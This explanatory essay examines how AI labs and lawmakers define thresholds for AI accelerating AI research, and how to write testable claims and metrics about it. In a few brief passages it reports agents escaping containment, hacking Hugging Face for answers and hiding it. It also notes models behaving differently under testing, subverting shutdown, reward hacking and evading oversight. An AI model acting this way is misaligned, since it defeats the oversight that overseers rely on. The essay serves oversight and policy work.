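### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind drew the line

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model was "High" if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. It was "Critical" if it could fully automate AI R&D. OpenAI would consider this threshold met if a model was a superhuman AI research scientist, or if it caused a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months.

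The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also set separate thresholds for acceleration and automation. The first was for AI that had substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. The second was for AI that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

Companies revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. The 2025 wording is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for working out what OpenAI and Google DeepMind must do now.

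| Threshold | Quantity | Baseline | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, acceleration | Twice the rate of capability growth | Expected and fastest past rates without significant AI help | Three generations for the past rate, none for the new one |
| Anthropic, replacement | All research scientists and engineers | Human cost, within a factor of 5 | None |
| OpenAI, High | One good assistant for each researcher | 2024 | None |
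| OpenAI, Critical | A generation in a fifth of the time | 2024 | Several months |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | A "substantial" acceleration | "Historical rates" | None |
| Google DeepMind, replacement | Any team working on AI | Roughly comparable cost | None |

In each case, the company itself judges whether it has crossed the line.

OpenAI's Critical threshold is the only one that requires the new speed to last. The model itself has to cause the speedup, so a speedup from buying more chips would not count, and OpenAI would have to separate the two effects. The test also depends on what counts as a generation, which a company can partly choose when it names its models. It is far less sensitive than Anthropic's test. A laboratory that improved its models three times as fast as before, mainly because of AI, could far exceed Anthropic's threshold without reaching the fivefold speedup that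 OpenAI's requires.

The High threshold is much lower. One good engineer for every researcher might roughly double research labour. With the exponents used above, that would make algorithms improve about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. OpenAI's count of 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday doesn't show whether its models have reached this level, because it measures hours worked, not the value of the work.

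Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold has no number, so two honest assessors could disagree about whether a 1.5x speedup meets it. The company's other threshold could mean either that AI can replace at least one team or that it can replace every team. AI might be able to replace a team that mostly tunes software for chips years before it can replace one that looks for new training methods.

### A small survey with a large conclusion

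Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how Anthropic staff used Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but did not think the report adequately supported it.

METR criticized the survey's size and wording, and also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". One answer matters more in a small survey, and Anthropic's early surveys covered fewer than 20 people. Even unanimous answers from so few people are weak evidence. If 16 randomly chosen employees all say that a model can't do some job, about one in six of their colleagues could still say it can, at the usual 95% confidence level.

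The survey was also a poor fit for the conclusion, which covered research in any field, because AI company employees know little about whether a model could automate research on energy or weapons. Anthropic could reply that current models are unusually well suited to AI R&D, so a model that can't automate it probably can't automate research in other fields. That is a sensible argument, but unless it is correct, a staff survey isn't evidence about other fields.

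METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. If the danger is that progress outruns safety work, showing that a model can't replace a researcher isn't enough, because a laboratory could go three times as fast even if every employee truthfully answered that Claude couldn't do their job.

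METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. Without this evidence, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. The lack of public reports is informative only if many outsiders have used the model, so it would not help in assessing a model that had never left the company. Anthropic prepared changes to the report, but in its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

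### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, acceleration had become the central question. In the public version of that month's *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It therefore considered its updated threshold for AI R&D unmet, though SiliconANGLE quotes it as being "less confident in this assessment" than before.

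METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private figures, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by calling this roughly two instead of less than two.

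Anthropic has a fair case. Its best estimate was below 2, it had a reason to think the true figure was even lower, and it admitted publicly that its confidence had fallen. A single indicator at 1.97 doesn't prove a doubling of overall capabilities. Besides a factor of 2, the test also requires that AI be a plausible cause and that the trend point to further acceleration.

"Not yet" suggests that the estimate was well below 2, but it was 1.97. If its typical error were 0.3 in either direction, there would be a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. If Anthropic's suspicion that the estimate was too high justified lowering it to 1.8, the chance would still be about 25%. Confidentiality could justify leaving out the figures behind the estimate, but competitors would probably have gained little from learning that Anthropic thought it might already have passed 2.

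METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to an Associated Press story that Boston 25 News ran. In its review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger is high. METR's criticism was therefore mainly about whether Anthropic had recognised the warning.

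On the same day, METR published a separate assessment of the pace at Anthropic, which made the company's position harder to defend. METR estimated a speedup of about 2x, probably caused mainly by AI, and saw no clear bottleneck ahead. These findings roughly match Anthropic's three conditions. In a comment quoted by thezvi, Cotra said the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

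Cotra's reading is the more natural one, but Anthropic could contest it. METR's claim was about well-specified tasks, while the threshold is about capabilities as a whole. METR also compared Anthropic's pace with its average from March 2024 to October 2025. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended pace without significant AI help, and AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code late in that period. Excluding those months might lower the baseline, while using the fastest stretch instead of the average would raise it. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger without the scores.

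The result of the replacement test is clearer. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic was therefore probably still well short of replacing its research staff when it was close to, or past, the doubling.

Anthropic's own published estimates had been rising. Thezvi recalls that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment, gave a speedup of at least 1.5. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. In his reply on 5 November, McCandlish neither accepted nor denied that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that the analysis he had promised would include "where we stand against our Responsible Scaling Policy", according to ETV Bharat. As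 the officer responsible for the policy, he is one of the two people who will decide whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi had also criticized the reasoning in the August report, saying that Anthropic several times concedes a version of an objection but leaves its conclusion unchanged. The factor of 2 seems a good example. Once Anthropic had written privately that it might plausibly exceed the threshold, it could have treated the threshold as crossed and accepted the mandatory outside review. This would have added little burden, since METR was about to start work anyway.

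### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Unlike a company policy, which the company can interpret generously, a law has to tell people in advance what they may not do. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, also describes a temporary pause on advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and a duty for the United States to seek international agreements. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* compares the penalties with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

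*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. An AI system qualifies if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

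The first definition covers a general-purpose model if it matches human performance broadly enough, whether or not it writes code for training other models. The summary doesn't specify which humans. Today's best models probably match an ordinary adult across a wide range of written work, but they would match the best expert in each field on many fewer tasks. A specialised system that is better than anyone at improving training algorithms but can do nothing else would probably fall outside the definition because its abilities are narrow, even though it might speed up AI research more than a general-purpose model that writes training code.

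The second definition is closer to what the sponsors fear, but nobody can test directly whether an AI could overthrow a government. Regulators would have to infer it from tests of separate skills, such as hacking and persuasion, and decide what level of each skill is too high.

The bill also outlaws systems with certain "precursor" traits. Sanders's office gave the example of "subverting shutdown commands", according to Gizmodo. A coding agent with full control of a computer can usually stop other programs, including one meant to shut it down. If the law covers everything a model is able to do, it could make such an agent illegal because of the permissions its user granted. If it covers only what a model tends to do, regulators would have to observe the behaviour, and a model might behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

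Critics have objected to this breadth. Reason magazine wrote in a November headline that the ban "would criminalize today's AI". The objection is strong against the permanent ban, because severe penalties require a clear definition of what is banned. It is weaker against the pause, because the sponsors intend the pause to affect present companies and it would last only until a regulator had written more detailed rules.

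The sponsors argue that companies are already losing control. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's announcement referred to an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. Casar complained that the technology was less regulated than the average food truck. The incident is good evidence for stricter rules on testing, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is the right threshold, because the agents didn't need to be superintelligent to cause it.

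### What a ban on recursive self-improvement would forbid

Reason also reported that Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would be narrower only under some definitions of recursive self-improvement. The table applies two of the earlier definitions to things laboratories do or might do.

| Practice | Ban on any feedback | Ban on AI building its successor unaided |
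|---|---|---|
| A model writes training code, and engineers review it | Illegal | Legal |
| A model produces training data for the next model | Illegal | Legal |
| An agent runs experiments overnight, and people choose which results to use | Illegal | Legal |
| Agents train a small model, weaker than themselves, without help | Illegal if the small model improves | Unclear |
| AI designs and trains a better successor, and one employee approves it | Illegal | Unclear |

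A ban on any feedback would forbid the ordinary work of every frontier laboratory and probably of many universities. It would be at least as disruptive as a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defined recursive self-improvement as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". This definition describes a trend well, but it would be unusable in a criminal law because it doesn't specify when a growing ability becomes an offence.

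A ban on unaided successors would not prohibit the first three practices. A laboratory could evade it by keeping one employee to approve each training run, as in the last row. Congress could require people to choose the experiments and understand the results before training continues, but inspectors would then have to judge whether the employee had understood them. The ban also would not cover a laboratory that went ten times as fast with its researchers still in charge.

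Congress could instead ban a runaway, in which each improvement makes the next come faster. This comes closest to the outcome that most worries the sponsors, but it would not make any of the practices in the table illegal in itself. Prosecutors would have to prove that the feedback was strong enough to sustain an acceleration. In the economists' calculation, changing a single assumption about algorithmic efficiency moves the strength of the feedback from 0.6, which is too weak to sustain an acceleration, to 1.2, which is strong enough.

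## How to write a claim that can turn out false

Policies, laws and forecasts about AI research all contain claims that somebody will later have to judge true or false. A claim is testable if people who disagree about it can agree in advance on what would show that it was wrong. "AI is speeding up research" isn't testable in this sense, because almost any result fits it. The following claim is:

> Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, the score of Anthropic's best model, released or not, will rise by at least 31 points on the version of the AECI that the company was using on 1 January. This is twice the 15.5 points a year that Anthropic's models gained before Claude Opus 4.5. METR will calculate the gain from Anthropic's dated scores and publish the result by 31 March 2028.

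The figure of 15.5 comes from Anthropic's trend line, as reported in *Over eight months of progress in two*. The wording is clumsy, but each part prevents a dispute.

### What each part is for

If a claim doesn't state a quantity and unit, two people can look at the same models and reach opposite conclusions. OpenAI's o3 was worse than the earlier GPT-4.5 by pretraining loss (0.902 versus 0.876, according to IT之家) but better by the AECI. Some quantities are poor choices for a claim about speed. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls the fraction of work done by AI "relatively useless", because having AI changes what work a company does.

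The organisation matters because METR's estimate was 1.9 for Anthropic but 1.4 for all developers together. If the claim "AI progress has nearly doubled" doesn't specify which it covers, people could use these estimates to either defend or attack it.

Disputes over the baseline are harder to notice. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier speedup to April 2024, when the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise almost twice as fast as before. METR's baseline for Anthropic starts in March 2024, so nearly all of it falls after that change. If Anthropic sped up as much as the field did in 2024, its present pace is about 3.6 times its pace before then (1.9 × 1.9). It would then be correct to call the present pace either "twice as fast" or "almost four times as fast", depending on the baseline.

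The sample claim needs no counterfactual because it asserts no cause. Anyone who adds "because of AI" has to describe the world without AI. Part of the jump at Claude Mythos Preview might have happened in that world too, since *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to its internal benchmarks. AI's net contribution also depends on what would happen to the chips that now run AI agents. A company without agents could use those chips for experiments, which makes the contribution smaller than if they sat idle. A usable counterfactual might be "with the same total spending, but no AI released after 2024".

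If a claim doesn't specify which tasks it covers, one side will cite mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and the other will cite work that is hard to score. The sample claim covers the same tasks as the AECI, which are mostly easy to check, so it doesn't cover research judgement.

The size of an effect means little without its duration. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 8 points more than Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months earlier, so Anthropic was gaining points at about three times its old rate over that period. If it had returned to the old rate for the other ten months of the year, it would have gained about 21 points that year, only 1.35 times as many as at the old rate.

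A claim should have a deadline, because without one it can always come true later. It should also have a separate date for publishing the answer, since the data may arrive months after the event.

The choice of data source can decide a close case. When Redwood Research judged a prediction that AI would write 90% of code, it counted the code developers commit to the relevant repositories, which is a stricter measure than the one behind the 90% that Anthropic's leaders have quoted. Similarly, the sample claim fixes the version of the AECI because adding a benchmark to such an index can change old scores.

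Finally, a claim needs someone to judge whether it came true, preferably an outsider. Anthropic judged its own speedup to be "not yet" a factor of 2 when one of its indicators implied 1.97. An outside judge would still need rules for close results and missing data. For close results, the rule could be to use METR's central estimate, however wide the uncertainty around it. If a company withholds the data, a claim it made about itself should count as failed, because otherwise the company could protect the claim by staying silent. An outsider's claim should count as untested, because the outsider didn't control the data.

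### Three sentences rewritten

The alarming version of a claim usually implies the modest one. If AI makes research four times as fast, it also makes research at least 1.2 times as fast, so evidence for the modest claim can't count against the alarming one. The two claims conflict only if the modest one has an upper limit. The thresholds below are only examples.

"AI is accelerating AI research" can mean that research is faster than it was, or that it is still getting faster. If Anthropic's best model keeps improving at 1.9 times the old rate, it will gain about 29 points in 2027. If the rate has been doubling every year since October 2026 and continues to do so, the gain will be about 50. The modest version predicts something like the first result:

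> In 2027, Anthropic's best model will gain 23 to 38 points on the present version of the AECI. By March 2028, METR will estimate from Anthropic's records that the gain would have been at least 5 points smaller if the company had spent the same amount but used no AI released after 2024.

The alarming version predicts something like the second:

> In 2027, the score of Anthropic's best model on the present version of the AECI will rise by at least 45 points, with more of the rise in the second half of the year than in the first. By March 2028, METR will estimate that the rise would have been at least 15 points smaller with the same spending but without the use of any AI released after 2024.

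A gain of 30 points would fit the modest version and refute the alarming one, a gain of 50 would do the reverse, and a gain of 15 would refute both.

"We see early signs of recursive self-improvement", the claim in OpenAI's policy proposal, has a further problem. Something is a sign of a runaway only if it is more likely when a runaway is coming than when it isn't. Faster coding is likely in both cases, so it is hardly a sign at all. A better sign would be how much more research people do when they get a better model. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration sustains itself if each extra index point raises research productivity by about 15%. Over 5 points, this compounds to roughly a doubling. OpenAI could therefore claim:

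> In the first half of 2027, we will give a random half of our research teams a model that scores 5 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the model the other teams use. Over three months, with equal staff and equal total compute, the teams with the better model will make discoveries that save 10% to 60% more training compute than the other teams' discoveries. An outside auditor will publish the result by the end of 2027.

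The alarming version would keep the same trial but predict a different result:

> In the first half of 2027, we will run this trial under the same conditions and with the same auditor. The discoveries of the teams with the better model will save at least twice as much training compute as those of the other teams.

A gain of 40% would show feedback, but too little to sustain an acceleration at present. If luck typically halves or doubles a team's output, the trial would need about 60 teams in each group to distinguish a 40% gain from a doubling, so OpenAI might have to combine several trials. Someone who uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI that builds its successor unaided would need a different test, in which agents train a model without human help.

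People who say "these are only better tools" often have a reasonable comparison in mind. CSET's workshop report describes observers who compare AI in research to modern programming languages replacing machine code, or spreadsheets replacing paper. But "tools" implies that people direct the work, while "only" implies that the effect is small. The modest version predicts both:

> Through the end of 2028, Anthropic will rate none of its AI R&D at level 5 on its automation scale, which means little or no human involvement. In early 2029, METR will estimate that AI made Anthropic's overall progress in 2028 at most twice as fast as it would have been with the same spending but no AI released after 2024.

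In the alarming version, people still direct the work but the effect is large:

> Anthropic will rate none of its AI R&D at level 5 before 2029. In early 2029, METR will estimate that AI made Anthropic's overall progress in 2028 at least four times as fast as it would have been with the same spending but no AI released after 2024.

An estimate of 1.7, close to what METR's present figures imply, would support the modest version and rule out the alarming one. Any work at level 5 would refute both, because AI would no longer be only a tool. The thresholds are far apart because the measurements are rough. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 around an estimate of 2 allows for error by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. With that much error, an estimate between about 2.7 and 3 could come from a true value of either 2 or 4.

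### Fourteen things a laboratory could report

All these claims depend on records that AI companies hold. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics and discusses what could go wrong with each and how sensitive the information is.

| What a company would report | Why it could mislead | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on AI research tasks | Real research is messier | Low |
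| Scores of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | The result depends on the tasks and the people | Low to moderate |
| How often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research | An AI might act differently without instructions | Low to moderate |
| Results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Models may notice that they are in a test | Low to moderate |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | The fall may come from scale, not new ideas | Low to moderate |
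| Staff estimates of how much AI helps | People misjudge their own speed | Low |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Staff may understate it | High |
| How researchers spend their time | Priorities may have changed | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI's work, and how long they took to find | Some defects stay hidden | Moderate to high |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | AI may evade detection | Moderate to high |
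| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | AI can make people more valuable before it replaces them | Moderate to high |
| How the company divides its compute | Customer demand also affects it | High |
| Compute as a share of R&D spending | Chip prices also affect it | Moderate |
| What AI may do without approval | Exceptions may be common | Moderate to high |

Companies will probably publish benchmark scores and staff surveys first because these are the two least sensitive metrics, but they are also among the weakest evidence about the pace of research. For some of the more sensitive metrics, including AI's part in high-stakes decisions and how companies divide their compute, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry.

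Several of the metrics measure oversight rather than speed, and they are most useful together. If AI has a larger role in high-stakes decisions and people also find more defects in its work, that is more worrying than either change alone.

### What economists ask for, and what is public

Cunningham and colleagues name three main gaps in the data: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the labs, how companies divide their R&D spending, and how much AI directly contributes to research.

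To calculate the growth of algorithmic efficiency, outsiders need to know how much compute companies used to train their models after 2024. Kaplan's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations gives only an upper limit. Suppose last year's model took 10^26 operations and this year's model reaches the same score with somewhere between 10^25 and 10^26. Efficiency may have risen by anything from almost nothing to tenfold. One reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that the largest models may have used more than 10^26, since the statement covers only "most" models. backslashN also reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, which makes it more useful than a limit on pretraining alone.

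Spending shares would help to show how strong the feedback is. If a company divides its budget efficiently and spends 20% of it on inference for research, 1% more inference should produce about 0.2% more research. Cunningham and colleagues use older estimates to work out that a model one index point better is worth as much as 15% to 30% more inference. The extra research from one more point is therefore

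$$x = \gamma \, S_K$$

where γ is between 0.15 and 0.3 and S_K is the share of R&D spending that goes to inference. With their other figures, x has to be above about 0.15 for acceleration to sustain itself. At the higher value of γ, inference would have to take just over half of all R&D spending. At the lower value, it would have to take more than all of it, which is impossible.

If a company published a share of 20%, the product would therefore be 0.2 to 0.4, below the threshold of 1, which would give outsiders a reason to think that its feedback was still too weak. The estimate of γ is rough because it combines two studies with different tasks and models, and newer agents may gain more from extra capability. Even so, a single percentage from a company's accounts would improve a calculation that now depends on staff beliefs about their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues found almost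 no data on this share.

One could measure AI's direct contribution as the share of technical advances that AI produced. It is hard to decide who produced an advance when a person had the idea and an agent made it work. CSET's report suggests counting the improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship. Researchers already argue about authorship, so they are at least familiar with this kind of judgement. Two outside reviewers could separately rate the same sample of advances and publish how often they agreed.

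More of this data is public than a year ago. OpenAI and Anthropic have published pretraining loss curves. Anthropic has also published a snapshot of how much of its AI R&D is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents and how it divides its compute. The compute breakdown leaves out salaries, so it doesn't show shares of total spending. OpenAI has published figures on experiments, use of agents and how often people step in. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that none of these metrics measures whether staff still understand the research, and that neither company has proposed thresholds that would trigger limits.

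### When a measure becomes a target

People with a reason to improve a number often find ways to do so without improving what it measures, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Kaplan raised it in response to OpenAI's suggestion that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the AECI. A limit on pretraining alone could also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal.

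Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability benchmarks, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up research. Several measures are harder to game than one, and Todd took a similar approach when he checked a range of indicators and concluded that it was too early to call an acceleration. But more indicators also make it easier to pick a convenient one. If six indicators each have a 10% chance of a false alarm and their errors are independent, there is a 47% chance that at least one gives a false alarm, but less than a 2% chance that three or more do. In practice the errors will often be correlated, so the second figure is too low. A claim should still specify beforehand which indicators count and how many have to agree.

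Exact numbers can also make a poor measure look better than it is. Chan and colleagues describe a benchmark on which reaching a score of 50% takes fewer resources every year while the best possible score stays at 75%. Efficiency would be rising quickly, but the best models wouldn't be improving at all. They also warn that automating the last task that holds research back might speed up progress enormously while barely changing the share of tasks automated. A precise claim about that share would miss the most important change. Anyone using a proxy should therefore name a second measure that ought to move with it, and stop relying on the proxy if the two stop moving together.

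### Secret evidence and outside auditors

The best evidence is often confidential, as METR's redactions show, but an auditor with access to the records could still say publicly whether a well-written claim is true. For example, the auditor could report that Anthropic's best model gained more than 31 points without revealing the exact gain or how the model achieved it.

Companies also sometimes choose openness despite its drawbacks. Jakub Pachocki, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts that publishing OpenAI's pretraining losses gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

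Auditors depend on what the company shows them. Chan and colleagues point out that a company might understate its automation to avoid government intervention, or overstate it to attract investors. Outside organisations could run the staff surveys themselves, using the same questions at every company. Laws could require disclosure, but CSET's report warns that strict requirements might give company lawyers more control over what staff now tell governments informally. Some participants with government experience thought this informal sharing worked well.

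### Views that can explain any result

In July 2025, CSET held a closed workshop with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some important areas. CSET concluded that new data might not settle this disagreement, because both groups had assumptions that let them explain away contrary evidence.

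For example, the models of the time were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected the models to the computer and predict that the models would soon catch up. The two groups also disagreed about what it meant that AI could do a growing share of research tasks. Those who expected fast progress thought each automated task would help to automate the next, while those who expected slow progress thought AI was doing the tasks that were easiest to describe and check, so faster automation only meant reaching the hard ones sooner.

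An explosion and a fizzle can look alike at first, since AI does a growing share of the research in both. The workshop's participants still agreed that collecting better data would be very valuable. CSET suggested watching how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then to having ideas and setting strategy. It knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy, and warned that evidence of progress in either might appear only shortly before full automation.

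People can still revise their views after registering a prediction, but readers can see when they do. In July 2025, people who blamed the software and people who blamed the models could each have written down how well they expected models to use a computer a year later. After several rounds of predictions, readers could see which group kept having to explain its misses.

Each group should also give probabilities. Suppose one group gives a result an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%. If the result occurs, a reader who thought the groups equally likely to be right should favour the first by four to one. If both groups give it 60%, the result can't help the reader decide between them, however carefully worded the claim is.
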